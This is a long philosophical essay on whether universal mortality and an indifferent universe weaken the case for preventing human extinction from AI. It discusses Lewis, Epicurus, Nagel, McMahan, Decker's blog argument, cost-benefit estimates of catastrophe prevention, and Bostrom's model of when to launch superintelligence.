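# Do human mortality and an indifferent universe weaken the case for preventing extinction?

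## The argument and the ideas needed to judge it

Human extinction means that no humans remain and none will follow. Philosophers disagree about how bad that would be and why, and their answers bear on how much people should do to prevent it. One reply to warnings of extinction is that they overstate how much it matters, because everyone alive will die anyway and humanity will end anyway, in a universe that has no purposes and is indifferent to human survival. People made this reply to fear of the atomic bomb in the 1940s, before the present worry about artificial intelligence (AI).

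The AI version of the worry reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted his estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause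 extinction and that more senior employees are more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

Figures of this size had circulated for years. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance to extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", according to the science writer Philip Ball in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. This time the audience was much larger. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while a very similar one by Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026) makes that comparison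 in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* and adds that a warning can spread this way whether or not it is true.

Many critics disputed the estimate or questioned the motives behind it. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, put the probability of complete extinction so low that it "isn't worth discussing", but took seriously the risk of AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Others suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing shortly before its stock offering. Both kinds of critic can agree that extinction would be terrible. But someone who answers that we all die anyway can accept Hubinger's 10%, or even 50%, and still deny that the number should change anyone's priorities very much. Evidence about AI systems cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about what is lost through death and extinction, and who loses it.

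### Lewis's essay on the atomic bomb

C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, gave both halves of the reply in one short essay, *On Living in an Atomic Age* (1948). He starts with the individual. He argues that people should live under the threat of the bomb as their ancestors lived with yearly plague or Viking raids, and as they themselves already live with cancer, air raids and motor accidents. His readers and everyone they loved "were already sentenced to death before the atomic bomb was invented", and the scientists had added "one more chance of painful and premature death". Lewis concludes that people should pull themselves together, and that if the bomb comes, it should find them working, listening to music, bathing the children or playing darts, not "huddled together like frightened sheep".

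Lewis had tried out the idea nine years earlier in *Learning in War-Time* (1939), a sermon given in Oxford in the first autumn of the Second World War. He considered whether students should go on studying while their friends' lives were in danger, and told them that war does not make death more frequent: "100 per cent of us die, and the percentage cannot be increased" (reproduced by the C.S. Lewis Institute). He did allow that war "puts several deaths earlier", which is a major concession because precautions against death have only ever changed when people die.

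Lewis was right that nobody's lifetime chance of dying can rise above certainty, but one more chance of dying soon need not be small. We can judge its size against *background mortality*, the deaths that occur anyway from ageing, disease, accident and violence. Worldwide, these come to about 170,000 a day, the figure the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Over ten years that makes some 620 million deaths, or between 7% and 8% of the number of people now alive. If Hubinger is right, AI more than doubles an average person's chance of dying within the decade. The increase is far greater for the young. Bostrom puts the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08% a year, which is under 1% in a decade, so adding 10 percentage points multiplies their risk more than tenfold.

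Lewis expects some readers to object to this first half of his argument. They might grant that premature death is nothing new but say that the bomb could destroy civilization completely and permanently. Lewis agrees that this is closer to the real point, then asks what his readers had thought would eventually become of civilization before anyone built a bomb. Astronomers do not expect the Earth to stay habitable, and physicists expect all the suns to run down and organic life to become impossible everywhere. With or without bombs, "the whole story is going to end in NOTHING". Even if it lasted billions of years, it would be so brief compared with the dead time before and after that Lewis cannot feel excited about its being cut short.

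The argument combines two ideas. One is *cosmic fate*, the physical processes that will end life on Earth, and probably all life, in the very distant future. The other is *cosmic indifference*, the claim that the universe has no purposes or concerns and so does not care whether humans survive. Either could be true without the other. An indifferent universe might have stayed habitable for ever, and many Christians have believed that a purposeful God will end the present world.

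Lewis does not conclude that the timing of extinction is unimportant. He compares nature to a sinking ship, but writes that even on a ship certain to go down eventually, nobody would hear "with indifference" that the boiler might blow up now. He claims only that passengers who had always known about the leak would be less frantic than those who thought the ship might arrive somewhere. A reader commenting on one online copy of the essay argues more forcefully that it matters considerably if a war wipes humanity out thousands or millions of times sooner than nature would have.

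Lewis sets up the bleak picture in the cosmic half in order to reject it, as the rest of the essay shows. If nature is all there is, he says, a person might commit suicide, pursue whatever pleasure is available, or defy the universe and live by human values regardless. He thinks defiance is much the best of these and more likely than the pursuit of pleasure to preserve civilization. But he argues that it fails because, if nature is all there is, the human standards that people hold up against the universe are themselves accidental products of it and as meaningless as the rest. Our reasoning would be an accident too, so we would have no grounds for believing the science that led us to this view. Lewis concludes that nature is not all there is and that human beings are spirits who come from somewhere else. A secular critic who uses the bleak picture to play down extinction is borrowing a premise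 that Lewis thought led to absurdity, and needs some other reason for saying that a doomed species has little to lose.

Lewis ends by warning readers "never to put survival first", since humanity's survival is worth having only if people can secure it by "honourable and merciful means". This limits what anyone may do to prevent extinction, but it does not make extinction a minor loss. Lewis even thinks that only people who care about something else more than civilization are at all likely to preserve it.

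### Staying calm and setting priorities

People still recommend the essay to those who are frightened of AI. The note above that same online copy singles out the first three paragraphs as especially helpful, and those paragraphs end just before Lewis reaches the end of civilization. They may work very well as consolation, which concerns how a person should feel and live under a threat they can do little about. How much money, labour and political effort a society should put into reducing the threat is a separate question, and the answer depends on how far the effort would lower the danger and how bad the outcome would be. A nervous passenger does well to read a novel during take-off, but that has no bearing on how much the airline should spend on maintenance. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe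 from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Nobody argues that engines need fewer inspections because every passenger will die eventually.

Some people hold both attitudes at once. In *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, the writer Ozy interviewed people who expect superintelligence soon but are calm about it. One of them, Matthew Gray, sits on the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports the community working on such risks. Gray describes ageing as a terminal condition he was born with, multiple sclerosis as one he developed later, and AI as the most recent. Ozy objected that an actuarial table gave a life expectancy of another 47 years, and that it would be upsetting to learn the true number was five. The interviewees found this naive, because a car accident or cancer could always have cut those years short. Yet they granted that the difference in probability matters,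 and that certain death in five years is worse than a 50% chance of missing the full span. On their account, AI risk is a much worse version of a problem they already had, which is a reason not to be shocked by it but does not change the case for working on it.

### What "weaken" could mean

The argument combines advice about calmness with the claim that human mortality weakens the case for preventing extinction. People can mean at least three things by this claim, and the three need quite different support.

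People who make this argument may mean that extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves. This view separates *going extinct*, the process by which humanity ends, from *being extinct*, the lasting absence of people afterwards. Humanity could end without violence, if everyone now alive reached a comfortable old age and nobody had children, and the absence would be the same as if everyone had been killed. An AI that killed everyone would cause both the killing and the absence. On this view, everything bad about that outcome lies in the killing, and the absence adds nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the loss of all later generations was much the greater part of what is bad. But even for someone who disagrees with Parfit, some eight billion early deaths are reason enough for a very large effort to prevent extinction of this kind.

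Whether the absence of people can be bad depends on a wider division in ethics. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, while an *impersonal view* drops that requirement. If a couple decide against having a third child who would have had a happy life, no child exists to have lost anything. On a person-affecting view, their decision therefore makes nothing worse on the child's account, but on an impersonal view the outcome may be worse because the world contains less good than it could have. Person-affecting views also differ over who counts. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, while other versions include everyone who will exist whatever we choose.

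The cosmic half of Lewis's reply is another way to argue that the absence adds little, and it does not require a person-affecting view. If humanity must end at some point, the absence will come anyway, and only its timing is undecided. The philosopher James Lenman has developed this idea.

A bolder claim is that the deaths themselves matter little because they were coming anyway. Lewis's phrase about the death sentence can suggest this, although he only meant to steady his readers. But every murder victim would also have died eventually, as will every patient a surgeon saves. Anyone who discounts deaths from AI for this reason has to discount murders and the deaths surgeons prevent too, or explain what makes them different.

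Finally, mortality may be a reason to accept the risk from superintelligence, as Bostrom argues. In reply to the slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence everyone dies, he says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since superintelligence might cure disease and ageing, and nothing else is likely to do so in time for most people now living. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. He also takes into account the other disasters that might befall humanity in the meantime. *Background extinction risk* is the chance, per year or per century, that humanity ends from causes other than the one under discussion. A family wondering whether a new gas stove might burn the house down already runs some risk of fire from the old wiring, so it can sensibly compare the total risk of fire with the stove to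 the risk without it. Bostrom's term, existential risk, is somewhat wider than extinction, but the same kind of comparison applies.

This last argument works only if the bolder claim about death, that deaths matter little because they were coming anyway, is false. The gamble is meant to save people from dying of old age and disease, which would have no point if that claim were true. A critic who dismisses concern about extinction because everyone dies therefore can't consistently accept Bostrom's reason for pressing ahead.

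## The view that extinction only brings forward deaths that were coming

Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog essay of 2026, nevertheless combines the two ideas. He writes about AGI, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. The essay moves quickly between several moral theories, but its main argument runs roughly like this:

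1. Everyone now alive will die, whether or not humanity goes extinct, unless AGI prevents it.
2. Extinction therefore adds no deaths. It is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen".
3. To be dead is only to have no experiences, so it cannot matter to the dead. Not existing counts as zero, not as a negative number.
4. We should go by the preferences of people alive now, and need not care about everyone who might have existed.
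5. People alive now would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality.
6. So extinction is one risk among many, and if the choice is between stopping AI entirely and building AGI at a substantial risk of extinction, we should build it.

Decker says that extinction from AI concerns him and that even a purely selfish person should want some safety work. He sets future generations aside, partly because the slightest change in events alters who is born. The remaining question is how much it matters if the eight billion or so people already alive die early.

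The claim about shuffling is true if it means only that the number of deaths stays the same, since each person dies once. Decker adds that someone who regards death as bad in itself should not mind very much when it happens. That would follow if the number of deaths were all that made death bad. But then saving a life with a vaccine would do no good, every birth would make the world worse by adding a death, and the sooner humanity died out, the lower the total would be. Hardly anyone believes this, and Decker does not seem to either. His argument depends much more on the claim that being dead is nothing to the dead.

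### Epicurus on death and Wells on extinction

More than two thousand years ago, the Greek philosopher Epicurus taught that death should not trouble us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. In *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan points out that this argument assumes a person can suffer a misfortune only if he exists when it occurs. McMahan calls this assumption the Existence Requirement.

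The Existence Requirement is easily confused with a cruder principle, that nothing can be bad for a person unless he experiences it as bad. McMahan imagines a man on holiday on a remote island. His life's work collapses at home on Friday, but a shark kills him on Sunday, before the news can reach him. The cruder principle implies that the collapse was no misfortune for him, because he never knew of it, whereas the Existence Requirement allows that it was, because he was alive when it happened. So examples of people whose friends secretly despise them, which philosophers often use against the cruder principle, do not count against Epicurus's own argument.

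In *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter*, Thomas Wells, who blogs as philosophersbeard, extends Epicurus's argument about death from one person to everybody. He thinks disaster films have taught us to confuse the horror of a massacre with the absence of people afterwards, much as we confuse dying with being dead. He argues that a species is only a category for sorting organisms, so it has no plans and no interest in its own survival. Its end need not hurt anyone either, since our descendants might slowly evolve into something else or upload themselves to computers. To the objection that a universe without humans would lose the kind of mind that can find beauty in the rings of Saturn, Wells answers that things would still matter to other living creatures, and that if those creatures disappeared too, nobody would be left to notice or care.

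This argument may or may not be right about being extinct, but it has little bearing on an AI that kills people. Wells sets aside "gigadeaths" and asks readers to think about a peaceful transition millions of years away. He also grants that extinction would end the things people care about, such as their children's future. To conclude from his peaceful examples that killing everyone would hardly matter, we would have to apply Epicurus's argument to each victim and say that a painless massacre harmed none of them.

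### What death takes away

McMahan, in *Death, Killing, and War*, reports that analytic philosophers broadly reject that conclusion and hold some form of the *deprivation account*, on which death is bad for a person because of the good life it takes away. In the classic statement of this account, *Death* (1970), Thomas Nagel agrees with Epicurus that there is nothing bad about the condition of being dead. Shakespeare has been dead far longer than Proust, but nobody thinks he has therefore suffered a greater evil. Nagel argues that we object instead to losing life, a good that Bach had more of than Schubert because he lived longer.

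Nagel argues that a person can suffer a loss without ever being aware of it. In his example, a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental state of a contented baby. A custodian keeps him fed and dry, and he doesn't mind his condition. Most people would still think something terrible had happened to him, but we see this only if we look beyond his present state to the person he was and the person he could be now. Nagel concludes that some misfortunes lie in the contrast between what happens to a person and what might have happened, so it is a mistake to ask when the victim undergoes them.

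This also answers Decker's comparison of death with sleep. He points out that he stops having experiences every night when he falls asleep, and asks whether it would matter if he died overnight and someone woke with the same memories. But sleep is harmless because the sleeper wakes up and carries on. Nagel notes that people who dread death don't usually mind being unconscious, as long as it doesn't substantially shorten their waking life. Most would think dying now about as bad as falling into a permanent coma now and dying twenty years later.

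McMahan attacks the Existence Requirement. He thinks we find it plausible because it holds for ordinary misfortunes such as toothache, which nobody can have without existing. Death is a special case, and denying that it is an evil because it fails a test that other evils pass amounts to ruling it out for being unusual. An Epicurean may feel that this only restates the disagreement, but it fairly places the burden of proof on those who defend the requirement. The belief that a healthy twenty-year-old loses something by being killed is about as firm as any belief we have about good and bad, and a principle would need more support than examples like toothache to overturn it.

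### Why the date of a certain death matters

On the deprivation account, it matters when people die even though they are certain to die. Keats died in his mid-twenties and Tolstoy at 82. Both were bound to die and will be dead for ever, but Keats lost decades of life that Tolstoy had. Nagel goes further and doubts that even a late death is harmless just because death is inevitable. If everyone were certain to die after six months of physical agony, the prospect would be no less unpleasant for being universal, and he sees no reason why a loss should differ from a pain in this respect.

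McMahan thinks Nagel overreaches by measuring death against the indefinitely long life we can imagine having. That comparison threatens to make everybody's loss infinite and leaves it unclear why dying at thirty is worse than dying at eighty. McMahan instead measures death against what would have happened otherwise, which is normally a limited number of further years and then death from some other cause. On this view, the fact that someone would have died anyway limits their loss to those further years. In one of his cases, a bus kills two men of about thirty, and the autopsy on one of them, Joe, finds a symptomless disease that would have killed him within two months. The bus therefore took at most two months from Joe and perhaps fifty years from the other man, so if we could have saved only one of them, we should have saved the other man.

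Only about a tenth of the world's people are 65 or over, according to United Nations projections in INED's *All countries*, and nearly everyone else can expect to live for decades. Decker would be right that extinction brings deaths forward by only a trivial amount if everyone were in Joe's position, but most people are not. And if AGI could abolish ageing, as Decker hopes, people killed by a badly built version might lose far more than decades, because a safe version could have come later.

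Another of McMahan's cases shows that even an imminent second threat does not always shrink the loss. In the charge of the Light Brigade, a soldier named Ivan shoots a young officer whom another soldier, Boris, would have shot a few seconds later. It would be absurd to conclude that the officer lost only a few seconds of life. McMahan's solution is to ask what would have happened without the whole chain of causes that led to the death. Without the war, neither soldier would have shot the officer, and he would have lived to old age. Joe, by contrast, would still have had his disease without the bus. By the same reasoning, if one company's AI killed everyone a week before a rival's would have, and both were products of the same race, it would be wrong to say that humanity had lost only a week. McMahan does allow that a person who can stop only part of the chain should consider what stopping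 that part would change, so what one company can achieve by holding back still depends on its rival.

McMahan's other refinement concerns the very young. A simple count of lost years implies that the worst time to die is just after one begins to exist, which would make the death of a fetus a greater misfortune than the death of a student. In McMahan's later essay *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, the size of the misfortune also depends on how strongly the individual is connected, through memory, belief, desire and so on, with the person who would have lived those years. A newborn has almost none of the connections that an adult has. The adjustment makes very little difference to how bad it would be to kill everyone, because babies under a year old are fewer than 2% of humanity (there were 132 million births in 2025, according to Our World in Data (2023)). It also gives somewhat less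 weight to an adult's distant years than to the near ones, and the near ones are those that an early extinction would take.

### Murder and epidemics

If bringing deaths forward did not matter much, it would be hard to say why epidemics are bad. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people, according to Charles Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, and all of them would eventually have died of something else. Epidemics are a useful test because they usually have no culprit. The reason for stopping one must therefore be what the disease does to its victims and to those who depend on them, rather than that somebody is violating the victims' rights.

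Murder also wrongs the victim, and how long the victim had left to live seems to matter even less to that wrong. McMahan points out that the law treats killing a permanently unconscious patient for an organ as murder, even if the patient would die within a day or two anyway and the organ would save someone's life. Killing a person of thirty also seems no worse than killing a person of forty, though the younger one loses more. McMahan infers that killing is wrong mainly because it fails to respect the person, whose worth does not depend on how much life is left. The fact that someone was going to die anyway therefore does less to excuse killing them than to make their death less bad.

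An Epicurean could try to condemn murder and epidemics for harming the living, who grieve, lose their parents or live in fear. These harms are real, but if they were all that was wrong with killing, killing everyone at once would be less bad than killing half of humanity, because nobody would be left to mourn. A theory that implies this is mistaken, and its most likely error is the assumption that the dead lost nothing.

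### Immortality as a prize

Decker's view also undermines his hope that AGI will bring immortality, since immortality has no value if death harms nobody. He might answer that AGI could still spare people the fear of death and the miseries of old age, which the living do experience. But that benefit is much smaller than the one he describes, and a sudden, painless extinction would also end fear and old age.

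McMahan has a better reply, which he offers as a fallback for anyone unpersuaded by his attack on Epicurus. Suppose a woman could have died five years ago but survived and has enjoyed her life since. It is clear who benefited, because she is alive to enjoy those years. Living on can thus be good for a person even if dying would not have been bad for her. This sounds contradictory because we usually assume that when one outcome is good for someone, any alternative that is not at least as good must be worse for her. McMahan accepts that rule for ordinary choices, such as between two jobs, where she exists either way. He sees no reason to extend it to choices where she would not exist in one of the outcomes.

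So Decker can consistently say that centuries of extra life would be good for people while the dead suffer nothing. But a death still shuts out something that would have been good for somebody, and McMahan thinks this is enough to make death bad, killing wrong and the fear of death rational. If extra centuries count in favour of building AGI, the decades that people already expect must count against killing them. The gamble might still be worth taking, as it can be for the heart patient in Bostrom's comparison, depending on the odds and on how much life there is to gain. But the life at risk has to be valued in the same way as the life that AI might add.

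Decker could also drop the talk of harm and rely only on what people alive now want, which he calls the more responsible thing to care about. He similarly bases his general ethics on the bargain that self-interested people would strike with one another. Many of them may well want immortality, but they also very strongly want not to die in the next ten years. It is hard to see them agreeing to a bargain that lets others kill them early because they would die eventually anyway.

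### Counting the expected deaths

People who say that we all die anyway often shift between a modest claim, that extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves, and a strong claim, that even those deaths hardly matter. A reader named Iain makes the modest claim in a comment on *Would it be bad if humanity were to become extinct?*, a post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog at Oxford. He agrees that an asteroid due next Tuesday would be bad for the people now living, but says he would "struggle to weep for the loss of the species qua species". The strong claim also needs an argument, like that of Epicurus, for why the eight billion deaths would hardly matter.

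On the modest claim, even a low probability of extinction matters a great deal. A 1% chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so this equals about sixteen months of deaths worldwide. At Hubinger's 10%, the expected deaths equal more than thirteen years of deaths worldwide.

The figure of 82 million deaths is an average, since a 1% risk of extinction would kill everyone or, far more probably, no one. If all that matters is what happens to people now alive, this makes less difference than one might expect, because each of them faces the same chance of dying as in a lottery certain to kill 82 million people picked at random, and few governments would regard such a lottery as one risk among many.

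Comparing extinction with background deaths by number alone understates the loss, because background deaths fall most heavily on the old, while extinction would kill people of every age. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, estimates that the American population has about 14.6 billion years of life remaining, or over forty years each. The rest of the world is younger on average but has a shorter life expectancy, so forty years is a reasonable round figure for everyone. A 1% risk of extinction then carries an expected loss of 3.3 billion years of life. Even if the average background death takes away as much as twenty years, a whole year of background mortality takes away about 1.2 billion. Extinction would also end the births that more than replace the people who die in an ordinary year, but that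 loss is separate from the loss to the dead.

### What prevention is worth to people now alive

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the cost-benefit methods that the United States already applies to road safety and pollution would alone justify paying to prevent global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. Their estimates for the next century, mostly taken from the philosopher Toby Ord, are 10% for a catastrophe from AI, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent and spread evenly over the decades, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Decker argues that people who drive to work, and so endanger others, can't object to AI for endangering them. One reply is that the risks differ in size.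 A person can find this relevant without being a consequentialist, since a right not to be put in serious danger need not be a right against every slight risk.

Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the package would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Government agencies value a life saved by looking at what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, for example by buying smoke alarms or turning down dangerous jobs. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end, and discount the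 benefits at 7% a year, the highest rate in the official guidance. That leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and that share is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the package would cost.

These valuations already allow for the fact that everyone dies. People who buy smoke alarms know they are mortal and pay anyway, because they would rather die later. Decker wants policy to follow the preferences of the living, and such valuations are the standard way to measure those preferences.

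The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit our evidence, and suggest that the measures would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a judgement, and the cautious assumptions leave little room for error. Counting only Americans alive today, the package doesn't pay for itself if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.08 points.

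A stricter test is to price years of life instead of lives, which gives full weight to the point that the victims would have died eventually. At $100,000 a year, the authors estimate a benefit of $412 billion, just above the cost. If people already alive again receive about 80% of the benefit, their share is about $330 billion, which is less than the cost. But the authors' best guess is that the package would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the benefit to people already alive would then be about four times the cost, even when measured in years of life. With a 3% discount rate and the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million a life, they estimate that the total benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

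Most of the money would go toward protection against pandemics, and at most $10 billion would go toward AI safety and governance. On the cautious figures for Americans now alive, that $10 billion would be well spent if it cut the risk of catastrophe by one part in 50,000.

Jones makes a similar calculation for AI alone and gives future generations no weight. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's annual output per person. The sum is large because death would take all the years a person has left, perhaps forty or more. Jones then builds a model in which the danger arrives once, after five to twenty years, and spending can remove only part of it. He runs it many times, with the risk of extinction varying between zero and 2%, and the best level of spending averages more than 8% of national income a year. Spending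 at least 1% is justified in most cases. The exceptions combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. Jones has no measurements of how well the spending would work, so he tries values ranging from no effect to removing nearly all the avoidable risk by spending one year's national income.

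## The view that mortal people should accept a large AI risk

The calculations by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley put a monetary value on avoiding a danger that brings no benefits. Superintelligence might bring large benefits, including an escape from the ordinary causes of death, and in his paper on its timing Bostrom considers how much danger would be worth accepting for them. He grants that AI could kill everyone, but argues that people who will otherwise die within a few decades have less to lose, and far more to gain, than people who warn about extinction usually acknowledge.

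### From risky surgery to 97%

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky heart operation. He rejects the comparison some writers make to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. His heart patient can expect to live only some months without the operation, because a small daily risk of a fatal attack adds up. The operation is much more dangerous than a day of waiting, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthier years. Whether and when to have it depends on the odds, how much the patient cares about distant years, and whether a more skilful surgeon will be available later.

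Bostrom then quantifies the comparison, counting only people alive now, which is one of several person-affecting views. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person has 40 years left. He supposes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's risk of dying at about 0.07% a year, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. He considers this conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides, though he told one reader that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration.

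The simplest choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 further years on average, and never launching gives them 40. Launching therefore gives more years as long as

x < 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 97%.

The threshold is so high because success would give people lives 35 times as long as the 40 years they can already expect. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%.

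When a reader took the formula to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, Bostrom replied that this would be a highly misleading way to put it. The formula shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk. It leaves out how the gains are distributed and whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as their fiftieth. His more elaborate models include some of these factors, but he says that even this analysis does "not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and a badly run pause might move the work to less careful developers or become a permanent ban.

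### When waiting is worth it

A patient might do better to wait for a safer operation, so Bostrom next lets the launch date vary. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one. P(t) is the chance that a launch at time t kills everyone, and it falls as safety research advances. In his Appendix A, the expected number of further years for someone alive today is

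E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁.

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the long life that follows. Differentiating E(t) shows that waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

yearly fall in P > m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

A person who waits a year has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch. They lose the long life by dying only if the launch would have succeeded, hence the factor 1 − P. But the year of waiting is also a year of life, worth 1/1,400 of the long life, and this value, m₁, is subtracted from the loss. Waiting is better when the improvement in safety is greater than the remaining loss.

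Appendix A assumes that P shrinks by a constant proportion each year, at a continuous rate r, so that its yearly fall is rP. Putting this into the inequality, people should wait until P has come down to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r) and then launch. If p₀ is the risk today, they reach that point at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

which is exactly Bostrom's formula for the best date.

With Bostrom's figures of m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1400, and a 20% risk, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or 0.0193. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year. Research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year slightly exceeds this at first, but Bostrom finds that waiting stops being worthwhile after about eight months, when the risk is still 18.6%.

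A lower risk makes waiting harder to justify, because people who die during the delay are more likely to have missed a launch that would have gone well. At 10%, Hubinger's figure, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 2.2 percentage points, more than a fifth of the total. At 1%, the required cut would be 2.4 points a year, more than the whole risk, so only a very brief delay could be worthwhile. The required cut falls to zero as the risk approaches 97%, the same threshold the simple formula gives. The best delays are longest when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but steady progress. At a 50% risk that shrinks by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. So long a wait would be unnecessary if progress were much faster, and would reduce the risk too little to be worthwhile if progress were much slower.

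These delays depend heavily on the death rate before the launch. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. The actual rate is only about 0.76%, because most people are fairly young and will die decades from now, whereas a constant rate puts many of those deaths in the next few years. With the actual rate in the same inequality, waiting at a 20% risk is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by only about half a percentage point a year. The actual rate will rise as the people now alive grow older, but it will stay well below 2.5% for at least a decade. Using it in the example above would make the best delay several years instead of eight months.

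An average also hides large differences between people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will give everyone. For now, such a person loses nothing by waiting and puts off the danger, so delay is in their interest even if safety does not improve. For someone with a 10% chance of dying this year, waiting a year when the AI risk is 20% is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by nearly eight percentage points. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, and that the two groups' interests conflict.

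### Distant years, better years and the worse off

So far, every year of life has counted equally, regardless of when it comes or how many years the person has already lived. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one at a time. The table uses a case in which research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the thresholds in the second column are calculated from his formulas.

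| What counts | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay at 20% risk | Best delay at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounted, and life after launch twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
| Discounted, twice as good, and extra years worth progressively less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

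Discounting has the greatest effect on the figure. Bostrom uses the term to mean a pure preference for sooner over later, because he has already allowed for the chance of dying in between. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an expected 40 years of ordinary life are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33. The longer life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one. Some philosophers think it irrational to care less about one's own future merely because it is distant. However, McMahan's view of the badness of death gives some support to doing so, since a person aged 900 might share very few memories or aims with the younger self who accepted the AI risk.

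The better life would be after the launch, the stronger the case for launching sooner, but only up to a point. However good that life would be, waiting is still worthwhile if it makes people sufficiently more likely to get it. With a 3% discount rate and the same rate of safety progress, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately if the risk were above about 34%.

Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He allows for this with a formula from health economics in which the value of a life grows more slowly than its length, roughly as length to the power 0.74. The formula still implies a fairly high tolerance for risk. Applied to undiscounted years, it implies that someone sure of 40 more years would accept a coin flip between living 103 more years and dying immediately. Anyone who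 would refuse that bet should set the acceptable risk lower than Bostrom does.

Giving extra weight to the interests of the worse off generally points to an earlier launch, because the sick and the poor have less to lose and many old people would die before a launch became safer. But some people count those who die before about 70 as badly off and think that living much longer adds little. On this view, there is less to gain from superintelligence, the young have a full life to lose, and the best delay is significantly longer. Bostrom suspects that the view is attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value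 their lives, but it provides very little evidence about the value of living a thousand more years.

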